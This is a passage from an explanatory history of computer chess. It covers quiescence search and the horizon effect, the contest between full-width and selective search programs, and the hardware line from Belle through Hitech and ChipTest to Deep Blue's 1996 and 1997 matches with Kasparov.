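The search described so far stops at a fixed depth, which can produce absurd scores. Suppose that on the last ply White's queen takes Black's queen. The formula puts White 9 points ahead, even though Black is about to take White's queen in return. Shannon saw that the formula makes sense only in quiet positions, where no exchange is in progress.

The usual solution is quiescence search. At the end of the main search, the program keeps searching through captures only, until none are worth making, before settling on a score. At each step a player may also decline to capture and accept the current score, because chess does not force players to capture. In the queen exchange, Black's recapture brings the score back from 9 to 0. This extra search can run many plies beyond the main one and still stay fairly small, because most positions offer few captures and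 every capture removes a piece.

A subtler problem is the horizon effect, which Berliner (1973) named in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* because the program's calculation takes no account of anything beyond the depth of its search. Hans Berliner was a computer scientist and a former world champion at correspondence chess. The standard example comes from his thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), and Friedel (2020) gives it in modern notation in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*.

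A black pawn on b5 is attacking White's bishop on a4. The bishop can retreat to b3, but Black then traps it by advancing another pawn to c4. A human player would accept that the bishop is lost and look for the best compensation.

A program that searches three plies and then examines captures in a quiescence search will reject an immediate bishop retreat. The three plies are the retreat, Black's pawn move to c4, and any move by White, and the quiescence search then shows Black capturing the bishop. The program instead finds a line in which White first pushes a pawn to e5 to attack a knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight, so Black does better to take the pawn. White then retreats the bishop to b3, which uses up the three plies. Black could still win the bishop by moving the pawn to c4, but the quiescence search leaves that move out because it is not a capture. The program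 therefore evaluates the line as losing a pawn but saving the bishop.

Sacrificing the pawn has not saved the bishop. On the next turn the bishop is in the same trouble, so the program searches for another delay and gives up a rook for a bishop. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and turn a comfortable lead into a hopeless position.

Friedel, whose article first appeared in 1983, describes a position in which Black is about to lose a rook but would win easily without it. A program of the time would instead push four pawns, one after another, into the path of the attacking bishop. The bishop takes all four, and the game is a draw. Marsland shows a similar position in which Black's queen cannot be saved. Four pawn moves and four captures fill eight plies, so even an eight-ply search can end with the queen apparently safe.

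Quiescence search removes the crudest cases, such as taking a protected rook with the queen on the last ply. Whether it removes the others depends on which moves it includes. If it had included attacks on trapped pieces as well as captures, it would have found Black's pawn move to c4, and Berliner's program would have kept its pawn. But each additional kind of move makes the quiescence search larger and leaves less time for the main search. Richard Greenblatt, who wrote MacHack-6, used a safeguard that needed less computation. Whenever the program found a new best line, it searched that line two plies further to check that the advantage remained. This works only for threats that take one move to carry out.

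The effect can also make a program use an advantage too soon. In another of Berliner's positions, White can advance a pawn and force Black to give up a knight for it. White would then have to checkmate with only a bishop and a knight, which is notoriously difficult. White could first make two quiet bishop moves that clear the way for the pawn to become a queen, but a three-ply search does not reach that far, so the program takes the knight.

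Berliner argued that deeper search could never cure the horizon effect, because it only moves the horizon further away. That is true in principle, and Marsland still found the effect in every program in 1991. Even in Deep Blue, switching from one kind of search to another partway down the tree could cause it. But searching far enough ahead helps a great deal in practice. When the chess news site ChessBase republished Friedel's article in 2020, Friedel wanted readers to be able to reproduce the four-pawn blunder, but the site's own chess program did not make it, even with only a thousandth of a second per move.

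### How much of this is chess?

Nothing in the alpha-beta pseudocode is specific to chess. It needs three things from outside: a list of legal moves, the position after a move, and a score. Given the rules of checkers and an evaluation function for it, the same code would play checkers. The three programs that Plaat and colleagues tested shared a version of alpha-beta, along with iterative deepening and transposition tables. Killer moves and the history heuristic also carry over to other games, since they depend only on which moves have worked elsewhere in the search.

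This method requires a game in which two players with opposite interests take turns, both see the whole position, and chance plays no part. In a game as small as tic-tac-toe, the program can search to the end and needs no evaluation function.

The benefit also varies from game to game. In tests by Plaat and colleagues, recognizing repeated positions made the smallest possible tree about four times smaller for chess at nine plies and about nine times smaller for checkers at 15 plies. It helped less in Othello because one move can change many squares, so the same moves played in a different order seldom lead to the same position.

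The features and weights of the evaluation function are specific to chess, and so is the practice of trying captures first. Quiescence search can be used in any game with sudden swings in advantage, but someone who knows the game has to decide which positions count as quiet.

In more advanced programs, it is harder to separate general search methods from chess knowledge. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe the parts of Stockfish, a leading chess program of 2016 with a similar design, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Some of its rules for searching deeper would suit any game, such as the rule for positions with only one sensible move. Others are specific to chess, such as the rule for checks, and its rules for cutting short the search of unpromising moves rely heavily on chess knowledge. Silver and colleagues concluded that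 adapting such a program to another problem would take a great deal of human work. They had a reason to stress this limitation because they were presenting a rival method that learned, but their description of Stockfish supports the conclusion.

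## Why did programs that searched overtake programs that imitated human players?

Most early chess programmers did not expect a search through every legal move to produce strong play. Shannon, who described such a search in 1950, called it a type A strategy and thought it would be slow and weak. Searching only three moves ahead for each side would mean evaluating about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes per move even at a microsecond per position.

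Shannon preferred what he called type B. A type B program would follow forcing moves until the position was quiet, which type A programs soon did too in their quiescence search. It would also skip moves that did not seem worth exploring. A second formula would rate each move before the search, giving high scores to checks, captures and attacks and low scores to most others. The score a move needed would rise as the search went deeper. The two camps long argued over whether a program should discard legal moves because they look bad.

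There were good reasons to expect imitating human players to succeed. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud while they chose a move, and in the example Shannon printed, the master considered only 16 lines of play and 44 positions. Shannon also wrote before anyone had described alpha-beta search. As Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon* points out, he and the programmers who followed him knew of de Groot's experiments but did not know that a program could safely skip most of the tree.

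The first computers were so slow that programmers had little choice but to search selectively. According to UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997), a type A program at Los Alamos, which considered every move, took 12 minutes to search four plies on a reduced board of 36 squares. Alex Bernstein's type B program for the IBM 704 searched four plies on a full board in eight minutes. It could do this because it considered only seven moves in each position, a limit recorded in Chess Programming Wiki's *Type B Strategy*. Seven moves at each of four plies give 2,401 final positions, whereas 30 moves would give 810,000.

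### Programs that reasoned like masters

Shannon also had the more ambitious idea of a program that recognizes standard situations as a master does. A master knows hundreds or thousands of them, such as a pinned piece or a rook that cannot leave the back rank, and each one suggests what to look at next. Shannon thought a program could do the same if someone described every such situation exactly, with all its exceptions. He warned that this would take a formidable analysis of the game, because chess books are written for people, who can grasp a general principle from one or two examples.

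Several groups tried to imitate human players. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon organized their 1958 program around goals, such as keeping the king safe or controlling the centre, and it generated moves separately for each goal. Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion, spent years on a program called Pioneer, which traced the paths by which a piece could reach a target and considered only the pieces that could help or get in the way. Pioneer never competed in a computer tournament. Ivan Bratko, Danny Kopec and Donald Michie worked on a much smaller problem, writing rules for single endgames, in which a few patterns cover most of what a player needs to know.

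Berliner had the strongest chess credentials of the American researchers and made the most explicit case against the prevailing method. In his 1974 thesis, he observed that no program since MacHack-6 had held a rating above class C, just below the middle of the range for tournament players. He concluded that something was wrong with the whole approach. He accepted that a program must search to check whether an idea works, but he objected to searching to find the idea, because that makes the tree so wide.

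His own program, CAPS-II ("Chess As Problem Solving"), first worked out each piece's duties, such as guarding another piece. When a line of play turned out badly, the program recorded a description of what had gone wrong and used it to pick out earlier moves that might have prevented the damage. This kept the search tree very narrow. CAPS-II considered an average of 1.5 to 3 moves per position and regularly reached ten plies, while the best ordinary programs reached five. A ten-ply tree of that width has from about 58 final positions to about 59,000.

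CAPS-II did well on collections of tactical problems, including some with long solutions that no other program of the time could find. But it missed problems that a shallow search of every move would have solved, and it played poor chess. Berliner had not yet programmed several of the tactical ideas it needed, and the program had almost no positional knowledge. A chess program, he wrote, "like a chain, hangs by its weakest link". He expected further programming to fix the weak links.

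### PARADISE, an expert system for chess

David Wilkins's program PARADISE (Pattern Recognition Applied to Directing Search) was the closest that chess came to MYCIN. It held a large body of chess knowledge as production rules (Wilkins, 1979, *Using Plans in Chess*).

For the position scored by hand earlier, in which White's rook can give checkmate on d8, such a rule might be that if a king has no escape from its back rank and an enemy rook can safely reach that rank, the attacker should consider a back-rank mate. (The wording is an illustration, not one of Wilkins's own rules.) Before searching, the program matched its rules against the position to produce a plan, meaning an aim and the moves that would serve it. The search then followed the plan and left out moves unrelated to it.

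PARADISE could test a plan by playing through the opponent's replies, whereas MYCIN could not try out a prescription to see whether the patient recovered. Because PARADISE's rules had already narrowed down the moves to consider, the test needed only a few dozen positions. Wilkins set no limit on the depth of the search, and the program found combinations as long as 19 plies.

That depth was far beyond any full-width search. With 38 moves per position and perfect ordering, alpha-beta would have to score about 6.4 quadrillion final positions to cover 19 plies. At 3,600 positions a second, the speed of the leading program of 1978, that search would take about 57,000 years. The comparison slightly overstates PARADISE's advantage, because long combinations consist largely of checks and captures, which leave few replies and which a quiescence search may follow anyway. The result is still impressive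 for a program that examined fewer positions than de Groot's masters sometimes did.

But Wilkins restricted PARADISE to tactically sharp middlegame positions, which someone had to select. Knowing that a position contains a winning combination is a large hint, and a player in a real game doesn't get it. Most positions contain no combination, and the player has to find a useful quiet move. PARADISE had no rules for that, so its results show a good deal about how well rules can guide a search, but not how strong a complete player built this way would have been.

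### The Northwestern program changes sides

While computers were slow, the best programs were selective ones of a simpler kind. They included MacHack-6 and a program that students at Northwestern University began in 1968, which won the first three American computer chess championships, from 1970 to 1972. Its main authors were David Slate and Larry Atkin.

In a chapter quoted in Chess Programming Wiki's *Chess (Program)*, Slate and Atkin described Chess 3.6 as a dinosaur whose "gross weakness" was bound to show in a series of humiliating blunders. It used one primitive evaluation function both to score the final positions and, earlier in the tree, to pick the few best-looking moves for further search. By their account, this was just enough to avoid losing pieces to threats one or two moves long and to play at the bottom of class C, which begins at a rating of 1400. The code was so disorganized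 that they had trouble even finding the evaluation function.

In 1973 Slate and Atkin started again. They had grown deeply dissatisfied with selecting plausible moves, although their selection worked much as it did in other programs, and a suggestion from the psychologist Peter Frey prompted them to drop it. Chess 4.0 searched every move. They called this "ostensibly a more primitive algorithm", but the new series of programs also had techniques that made a full-width search practical, including iterative deepening and a large transposition table.

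Chess 4.0 won its first championship within months, with three wins and a draw. In January 1974 it entered a tournament with 50 human players and scored 4.5 points out of 6, a performance rating of 1736 according to *CHESS x.x Chess Program* (2020). That looks like a gain of about 200 to 300 points over Chess 3.6. Six games are a small sample, though, and the programmers had changed more than the search method. They had also rewritten the whole program and added a library of 5,000 opening positions.

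The next jump in playing strength is easier to explain, because only the computer changed. In July 1976 Slate and Atkin entered the previous year's version of the program in a California tournament, running it on a faster machine. It won all five of its games against people rated between 1693 and 1784. One opponent called it the "strongest 1572 player that he had ever seen", and a player with that rating should have scored about 1.4 points. Frey reports in *CHESS 4.5* that Slate and Atkin were as surprised as anyone. The following February the program won the Minnesota Open against a field that included players rated above 2000.

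The program had not become a master. In April 1977 it lost convincingly to David Levy, an international master who had bet that no program would beat him by September 1978. Frey thought Levy had taken advantage of its inability to make long-range plans, the fault that Berliner and Wilkins wanted to fix. Levy later won the bet. At five-minute chess, however, the program beat the grandmaster Michael Stean, and Frey noted with surprise that full-width programs seemed to do better against people in fast games than in slow ones. People with little time overlook short tactics, which a program that tries every move will find if they fall within its search depth.

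### Belle against Chaos

By the end of the 1970s few selective programs were left. One of them, Chaos, had beaten the favourite, Chess 4.0, at the first world computer championship in 1974. At the third, in Linz in 1980, Chaos tied for first place with Ken Thompson's Belle, a full-width searcher running on purpose-built hardware, but Belle won the play-off convincingly. Marsland called this perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search more than makes up for an apparent lack of knowledge. He added that even in 1991 artificial intelligence researchers did not readily accept the idea.

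The play-off was weak evidence for searching every move because Belle and Chaos also had different developers, different evaluation functions and very different machines. The histories of other programs are stronger evidence. Cray Blitz began as a selective program, but its developers found that the time saved by discarding moves was often not worth the risk. They gave up selection when they got access to a faster computer, and won the world championship in 1983. The Canadian program Awit stayed selective, and its best result was a tie for second place at that championship.

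Berliner and his colleagues built the chess machine Hitech to run a selective search method called B\*, but it played so well with ordinary alpha-beta search that they, too, lost interest in their original plan. In *B\* Probability Based Search*, Berliner and McConnell (1994) wrote that in retrospect it had been foolish not to pursue both methods. By then they had returned to B\*, and they reported that it was the best purely selective searcher so far.

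### What selection cost

Alpha-beta skips a move only after proving that it cannot affect the program's choice. A plausible-move filter judges moves by appearance, without searching them, so if it wrongly discards one, searching the remaining moves more deeply will not reveal the mistake.

Small error rates add up quickly over a game. Suppose a filter keeps the critical move 98 per cent of the time, and a game contains 40 positions where it must do so. The chance that it never fails is 0.98 to the 40th power, or about 45 per cent. Not every failure loses a game, but the filter is also applied within the search tree, where dropping the opponent's best reply can make a blunder look attractive.

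Discarding moves by a quick rating worked worst in defence. Berliner and McConnell report that it often failed when a position called for good defence, because nobody could specify what useful defensive moves have in common. A program can easily recognize a check or a capture, but it can't tell a quiet king move that stops a threat three moves away from any other quiet king move until it has searched far enough to find the threat.

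Applying knowledge also slowed programs down. In *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991), the record of a panel at that year's main artificial intelligence conference, Jonathan Schaeffer noted that no competitive chess program used the field's programming languages or its ways of representing knowledge, because they were too slow. If each further ply multiplies the work by six, a program that spends 100 times as long on every position searches about two and a half plies less deeply. Its rules have to improve its play enough to make up for the lost depth in every kind of position.

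Faster computers helped search programs more than rule-based ones. A machine six times faster lets a full-width program search roughly one ply deeper without any change to its code, as the California tournament showed. It also lets a rule-based program match its rules sooner, but doesn't add any rules the program lacks.

Gaps in the rules hurt a chess program more than they hurt MYCIN. MYCIN's builders could limit it to blood infections and meningitis and leave other patients to someone else. A chess program has to play whatever position comes up, and its opponent can steer the game towards positions it handles badly. A full-width program also had gaps, as Levy demonstrated, but it was at least minimally competent in every position because it searched them all in the same way.

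### "Engineering, not science"

None of this proves that imitating human players could never have worked. The panel's chairman, Robert Levinson, said full-width search had been "so successful that little else has been tried". Researchers who did try other methods, such as Wilkins, had mostly worked on only a small part of the game, so they never had to make their programs apply knowledge fast enough to play a whole game.

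Schaeffer was harsher, although he had written a strong chess program himself, Phoenix. He said most current work on chess programs was "engineering, not science". Programmers worked on making a move generator 10 per cent faster and neglected long-term projects, such as programs that learn, because speed brought results so reliably. After more than 30 years, he said, nobody understood how search and knowledge interact or what errors each introduces, and nobody was even building tools to make chess knowledge easier to write down. He credited the field with showing how far brute force (fast full-width search) could go and with ideas that were useful elsewhere, such as iterative deepening, but he doubted that these justified the effort.

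Thompson (1990), who was on the winning side, had made a similar point in the preface to a book on computer chess. He wrote that the strongest programs contained no real secrets and were all "intensive applications of technology and known techniques".

Schaeffer also predicted that conventional methods would be inadequate to defeat the world champion in a match "for a long time to come", but Deep Blue did it six years later. The failed forecast does not undermine the complaint, because a faster machine can win a match without anyone learning how its knowledge and search contribute to the result.

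Marsland, another member of the panel, defended the competitions that Schaeffer blamed for the narrow focus. He saw twenty years of championships as a long series of experiments that showed publicly which methods worked. He thought other branches of artificial intelligence, such as language translation, would benefit from similar competitions.

Twelve years after his paper on PARADISE, Wilkins no longer argued for chess as a research problem. The game had turned out to be small enough for brute force, and he saw little research interest in the last few hundred rating points. He recommended Go, or a contest in which programs would receive the rules of an unfamiliar game only when the match began. He argued that brute-force programs would be at a disadvantage in such a contest because nobody could have fine-tuned their evaluation functions beforehand.

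## How did chess machines rise from master level in 1983 to beating the world champion in 1997?

Once full-width search became standard, the simplest way to improve a chess program was to run it on a faster machine. Ken Thompson measured the effect of speed by having Belle play itself at different search depths. Each additional ply required about six times the speed and added about 200 rating points, but the gain began to shrink beyond eight plies. If it had kept shrinking, no affordable hardware would have reached the world champion's level. However, Hsu, Campbell and Hoane (1995) note in *Deep Blue System Overview* that the slowdown did not appear when engineers built faster machines.

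| Machine | Hardware | Positions per second | Rating | Best-known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belle | Circuit boards built for chess | roughly 160,000 | 2203 or 2250 | World computer champion, 1980 |
| Cray Blitz | Cray supercomputer | 100,000 | 2258 after one event in 1981 | World computer champion, 1983 and 1986 |
| Hitech | 64 chess chips | 120,000 | 2405 in 1988 | Pennsylvania state champion, 1988 |
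| ChipTest | One chess chip | 400,000–500,000 | 2506 performance in one event | North American computer champion, 1987 |
| Deep Thought | Two chess processors | 750,000 | 2552 in 1990 | Beat Bent Larsen, 1988 |
| Deep Blue, 1996 | 216 chess chips | 50–100 million | none | Lost to Kasparov, 4–2 |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 480 chess chips | 126 million | none | Beat Kasparov, 3.5–2.5 |

The ratings in the table are American ones. In this period they ran about 100 points above international ratings.

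### Belle, Cray Blitz and the first master rating

Belle got its speed from circuits that did nothing but play chess. Its move generator worked like an electronic chessboard. To find a capture, every piece of the side to move sent signals at the same time along the lines it could move on. The circuits compared the enemy-occupied squares that received a signal and selected the one with the most valuable piece. That square then sent signals back, and the circuits selected the least valuable attacker. These two steps were enough to find a capture such as pawn takes queen, the kind of move that alpha-beta search should try first. An ordinary computer would have to check the board piece by piece. Hsu (1999) describes this procedure as it worked in Deep Blue's chips, which still used Belle's basic method.

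Accounts of Belle's peak rating differ slightly. *HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master* (Berliner, 1988) gives 2203, while the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's history of Cray Blitz gives 2250. Both figures are above the master threshold of 2200. Sources also differ by a year on when Belle reached master level. Hsu and colleagues give 1982, but an earlier article by Hsu's group gives 1983.

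Belle has a better claim than Cray Blitz to have been the first machine to play at master level. It scored 8.5 out of 12 at the 1983 US Open and won the Fredkin prize for being the first to reach that level. Cray Blitz had won all five of its games at the 1981 Mississippi State Championship, including one against a player rated 2262, and came out with a rating of 2258. But five games are very few, and a perfect score is especially hard to interpret because Elo's formula gives no finite performance rating to a player who wins every game. Berliner wrote that Cray Blitz never did much against human opponents and blamed its poor chess knowledge. He led a competing project, but Cray Blitz's later record against people gives no reason to disagree with him.

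Unlike Belle, Cray Blitz ran on a general-purpose computer, a Cray X-MP, which was one of the fastest in the world. Robert Hyatt and Albert Gower of the University of Southern Mississippi wrote the program. Harry Nelson, a programmer at Livermore, offered to make it faster and rewrote its routines one at a time for the Cray.

Cray Blitz won the world computer championship in 1983 and again in 1986, the second time on a tie-break. Between the two titles it lost a match 4–0 to David Levy, the international master who had won the bet against the Northwestern program. According to LLNL, hardware failures cost it two of the games, but Hyatt did not think it would have won the match without them. Hsu thought the two sides were about equally strong and attributed the result to Levy's skill at exploiting typical computer weaknesses. Titles won against other programs were evidently a poor guide to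 how a machine would do against a person who had prepared for it.

### Hitech gets better without getting faster

Hitech generated its moves on 64 chips, one for each square of the board. Carl Ebeling, a student at Carnegie Mellon, built the hardware, and Berliner wrote the patterns it used to judge positions. In October 1985 Hitech reached a rating of 2233, a record for a computer. By July 1988 its rating had reached 2405, which made it the first computer senior master, the American class above master.

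The speed of Hitech's hardware had not changed in those years. Berliner attributed the machine's rise to improvements in its knowledge and search, although he admitted that much of the early rise came from opponents who did not take Hitech seriously and threw away winning positions. But by 1988 about a third of players used their right to refuse a game against a computer, and most of the others arrived well prepared. Some said they had collected every Hitech game they could find.

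Hitech's rating passed 2400 when it beat Ed Formanek in the last round of the Pennsylvania State Championship. Formanek, an international master rated 2485, needed only a draw to win the title. Hitech won in 76 moves, most of them in an endgame. The rules allowed a computer to be champion but not to collect the trophy, so it went to Formanek, who gave it to Hitech's team.

Over the previous year, Hitech scored 15–0 against players below master level, 14.5–6.5 against masters and 3–1 against senior masters, but only 1–7 against the fifty best players in the country. Berliner's explanation was that players rated above 2500 could still calculate further ahead than a machine, and that a machine stays inferior to any class of players who can do so.

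Berliner also forecast that a computer would be world champion by 1998 if ratings kept rising at the same pace. The best computer rating had risen by 965 points in the 22 years since MacHack-6, or about 45 points a year. His date was within a year of the actual win in 1997, though he thought it very hard to say what the machine would need.

### ChipTest and singular extensions

Feng-hsiung Hsu, a graduate student at the same university, thought a single chip could do the work of Hitech's 64. He spent six months designing one with about 36,000 transistors, using a refined version of Belle's move generator. It could process two million moves a second, ten times as many as Hitech's whole array. Three other students, Thomas Anantharaman, Murray Campbell and Andreas Nowatzyk, joined him. They built a complete machine, ChipTest, in seven weeks for the 1986 North American computer championship,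 using parts worth at most about $1,000. To save time, they left castling and the rule on repeated positions out of the fast hardware, and a program on an ordinary workstation handled both in the first few plies of each search. ChipTest won as many points as it lost at the championship.

Hsu got an idea from a game at that tournament between two other programs, Bebe and Lachex. Both sides had followed a long line in which each player had only one good move at every turn. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Singular Extensions*, neither program had calculated to the end of the line, and Lachex won by luck. A uniform search looks no deeper into such a line than into thousands of pointless ones, even though the outcome of the game depends on it.

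Hsu's remedy was the singular extension, which searches a move more deeply when it is much better than all the others. Suppose the best move in a position scores +0.5 pawns and the programmer has set the required margin at one pawn. The program runs a shallower search on each of the other moves to check whether any of them reaches −0.5. This takes less computation than a normal search because it is shallower and only has to determine whether a move reaches that threshold. If no other move does, the best move is singular, and the program searches it again to a greater depth.

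This helps against the horizon effect. When a bishop is trapped, its owner may at first have several ways to delay the loss, but these run out, and near the end there is only one reasonable move each turn. The extra depth therefore goes to the lines that a fixed-depth search would cut off too early. In one game, ChipTest's successor shocked a master by announcing a forced checkmate within 19 moves.

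Singular extensions brought back selective search in a safer form than the old plausible-move filters. The program still searches every move to a basic depth and selects only which lines to search further, so a wrong choice wastes some time but doesn't remove any move from the basic search. The test for a singular move uses only scores, so it needs no chess knowledge and would work in other games.

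In 1987 ChipTest won every game at the North American championship, including one against Cray Blitz, the reigning world computer champion. By then it was searching 400,000 to 500,000 positions a second. Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu (1988) reported evidence that singular extensions were the main reason for the victory, though many people credited the speed. They were describing their own invention, and a handful of games cannot separate the two causes. Thompson's measurements do suggest that speed was not the only cause. ChipTest was about four times as fast as its best rivals, which is worth roughly three-quarters of a ply, or about 150 rating points. That is a solid advantage, but not normally enough to win every game. A modified version of singular extensions went into the program Stockfish in 2009 and was apparently the main cause of a large jump in its strength.

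### Deep Thought beats a grandmaster

The students' next machine, Deep Thought, had two processors on one large circuit board. Hsu's adviser provided about $5,000 to start the project. From August 1988, the machine searched around 750,000 positions a second.

In January of that year a reporter asked Garry Kasparov whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, and he answered, "No way." In November Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title, at a strong tournament in Long Beach, California. It won six games, drew one and lost one, tying for first place with the grandmaster Anthony Miles. Machines could not win prize money, so Miles took the $10,000.

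Two months before Larsen's loss, Hitech had beaten another grandmaster, Arnold Denker, 3.5–0.5 in a match, but Denker was 74, largely retired, and rated only about 2300. Larsen lost to Deep Thought in an open tournament, and the machine went on to produce similar results. Hsu and colleagues reported that by the summer of 1990 it had scored 50 per cent in ten games against grandmasters and 86 per cent in fourteen against international masters. Its American rating was 2552, in the lower half of the grandmaster range.

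Kasparov was still far ahead. In October 1989 he played two games in New York against an experimental six-processor version that could search more than two million positions a second, and won both easily. Early the next year Anatoly Karpov, the previous world champion, beat the two-processor version, which blundered after reaching a clearly drawn position.

Three of the team, Hsu, Campbell and Anantharaman, had by then moved to IBM, and they calculated how much speed they would need to match Kasparov. They estimated his lead at 350 rating points, then added 200 because he had studied all the machine's games before the New York match. At 200 points per ply, closing the 550-point gap would take almost three more plies. Each ply needed six times the speed, so three needed 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times the speed. Deep Thought's usual version searched about 700,000 positions a second, so the target was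 roughly 150 million a second.

The estimate assumed that each extra ply would still add the 200 points Thompson had found, even at depths no machine had reached. Deep Thought and, to a lesser extent, Hitech offered some encouragement, since both already played better than expected from Belle's results for machines of their speed. Hsu and colleagues could not explain why, but they suggested that selective search might help only on fast machines, or that programs that search deeply might need different chess knowledge from those that search less deeply.

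The designers first built an intermediate machine, Deep Thought 2, which had up to 24 processors, searched 3 to 5 million positions a second, and beat the Danish national team 3–1 in 1993. It also exposed problems that more speed would not fix. For example, its hardware could not recognize that endgames with bishops on opposite colours tend to be drawn, and a software patch for this slowed the whole system down. The original Deep Thought had also lost a correspondence match to Mike Valvo, who had clearly calculated further ahead than the machine. The designers concluded that the machine had to search both deeply and very unevenly, following some lines of play much further than others.

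### How Deep Blue divided the work

Hsu spent three years designing a new chip for Deep Blue. The old chip had only generated moves, but the new one also scored positions and ran its own search, so each chip was a complete chess machine. It searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Hsu estimated that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what the chip did for a single position.

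The 1997 version had 480 of these chips attached to an IBM supercomputer with 30 processors, 16 chips to each. In a 12-ply search, one processor, the master, searched the first four plies, which led to about a thousand positions. It divided these among all 30 processors, which searched another four plies and reached about a million positions. The chess chips then searched the last four plies and the captures and checks beyond them.

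Flexible software searched near the top of the tree, and fast, rigid hardware searched the bottom. The software handled less than one per cent of the positions, so the programmers could make it elaborate without slowing the machine much. Yet it controlled two-thirds of the search depth, which was enough to decide which lines to search more deeply. It also had a transposition table, which the chips lacked.

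### The credit scheme

Deep Blue's rules for those decisions grew out of singular extensions. The basic unit was a pair of moves in which one player makes a threat and the other has only one good answer, or very few. Ideally the program would search two plies deeper for every such pair, so that forced moves used up none of its normal depth. But chess has so many forcing moves that the search would practically never end.

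The team's solution was to give each forcing pair credit instead of an immediate extension. The credit was less than the full two plies, 1.75 for example, or still less if the reply was not so clearly forced. The program converted the credit into extra plies only when a line of play had built up enough of it. One check and one forced reply mean little, and an ordinary search can see past them, but a series of them is more likely to be an attack that decides the game.

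If the limit is 2, one forcing pair worth 1.75 leaves a player's credit below the limit, so the program does not extend the line. A second pair in the same line, worth 1.5, brings the total to 3.25. The program subtracts the limit, which leaves 1.25, and rounds up, so the line gets two extra plies. It then deducts those two plies from the 3.25 credit, leaving 1.25 towards a later extension.

White and Black had separate credit accounts. When both sides play their best moves, both may be making forced moves, and a single account would fill so fast that the search would become unmanageably large. When one side used credit, the other lost the same amount. The program also did not count a move as forced if it led to a worse result than the player could already get elsewhere, because a sensible player would avoid that line.

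Campbell and colleagues found that this selective search typically reduced Deep Blue's full-width depth by two plies. In three minutes it still examined every line to an average depth of 12.2 plies, which they believed guarded against simple mistakes. Hsu reported that it searched forcing lines to about 40 plies.

### What the hardware delivered

Deep Blue's 480 chips could in theory search about a billion positions a second. Hsu's group had announced that speed in 1990 for a machine they hoped to have playing by 1992. In the 1997 match, Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions a second in searches longer than a minute, with speeds close to 200 million in quiet positions and about 100 million in tactical ones. At the average speed, a three-minute search covered about 23 billion positions.

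It was hard to keep all the chips doing useful work. Campbell and colleagues estimated the full system's efficiency at about 8 per cent in tactical positions and 12 per cent in quiet ones, so 480 chips did the work of roughly 38 to 58 fully efficient ones. Alpha-beta search is hard to divide among processors because it uses the result of searching one move to skip work on the next. If many processors search different moves at once, they either wait for each other's results or examine positions that a single processor would have skipped. Long forcing lines are even harder to divide because they contain few alternative moves.

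The average speed was a little below the 150 million positions per second that the team had once calculated it would need to equal Kasparov. The match does not prove that calculation right, because the chips, the search and the evaluation function had changed as well as the speed.

### Philadelphia, 1996

The first match with Kasparov, in February 1996, used an earlier version with 216 chips. Chabris reports in *The Last Human Champion?* that the team got access to the complete machine only about two weeks before the match and that the program still crashed about once every four hours.

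Deep Blue still won the first game, becoming the first computer to beat a reigning world champion at the standard time limit. Kasparov had accepted weak pawns in return for an attack, a trade that people usually evaluate better than machines do, but Deep Blue took the pawns and defended successfully. Kasparov won the second game by patient manoeuvring and the next two were drawn, so the score was level with two games left.

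In the fifth game Kasparov, short of time, offered a draw after 23 moves. Deep Blue's evaluation slightly favoured him, but its team turned the offer down because they wanted to learn more about the machine. Deep Blue then played several weak moves and lost. In the last game it was a pawn ahead, but its pieces ended up hardly able to move. Kasparov won the match 4–2.

Hsu thought Kasparov had found the machine's weaknesses in the first four games and then exploited them, as Levy had done to Cray Blitz. For the rematch the team more than doubled the number of chips, but they spent most of the time between the matches on the evaluation function. They also made its weights adjustable from software so they could correct a weakness overnight if Kasparov found one. Campbell told AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* that Kasparov "wasn't able to use the same tricks he used in 1996".

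### New York, 1997

Kasparov won the first game of the rematch in May 1997. In the second, he resigned in a position he could apparently have saved. Three draws followed. In the sixth game, he chose a line of the Caro-Kann Defence that leading grandmasters already considered extremely dubious, and he lost quickly. Deep Blue won the match 3.5–2.5. Lichess' *Kasparov's ruin* attributes his choice of opening to the second game, which convinced Kasparov that the machine was getting human help and distracted him for the rest of the match.

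The result showed that a machine could beat the world champion in a match under regulation conditions, but not which of the two was stronger. Kasparov was rated about 2815, and scoring 3.5 out of 6 against him amounts to a performance rating of about 2875, but Hsu himself warned against taking that number seriously. If two equal players draw half their games, each has a 39 per cent chance of winning a six-game match outright. On similar assumptions, a player 100 points weaker wins about one match in ten.

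Other results make luck a less likely explanation, though they involve smaller versions of the machine. Deep Blue Jr., which ran on a single processor with up to 24 chips, beat the grandmasters Larry Christiansen and Michael Rohde by 1.5–0.5 each before the rematch. Against the grandmasters working on the project, whose ratings averaged in the high 2500s, it scored better than three to one. That is a performance rating above 2700, which would have put it among the ten best players in the world. These were practice games, and IBM was paying some of the opponents, but they lost despite knowing the machine better than Kasparov did.

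### Kasparov's objections

Kasparov said afterwards that some of Deep Blue's moves showed deep intelligence and creativity, and he suggested that a strong human player had intervened in the second game. IBM denied this and said that people had changed the program only between games, which the rules allowed. Hsu later wrote that the team did adjust the weights between games. Kasparov asked for the machine's records of its calculations, which IBM refused to provide at the time but later published on the internet. His accusation rested mainly on the quality of the moves, but a machine built to beat him could be expected to make surprisingly good moves.

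Kasparov had a better case when he complained about preparation. IBM's team could study hundreds of his games, but he had no access to Deep Blue's recent games. In 1989 the team had estimated that studying a computer's games was worth 200 rating points to him, which is more than enough to reverse a result as close as 3.5–2.5. The match therefore measured how he did against an opponent he hardly knew and whose settings could change from day to day.

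A longer match, or a third one with games supplied in advance, would have answered most of these questions. Kasparov demanded a rematch, but IBM declined and retired the machine. The full 1997 system played only those six games under tournament conditions.

### The same path on a desk

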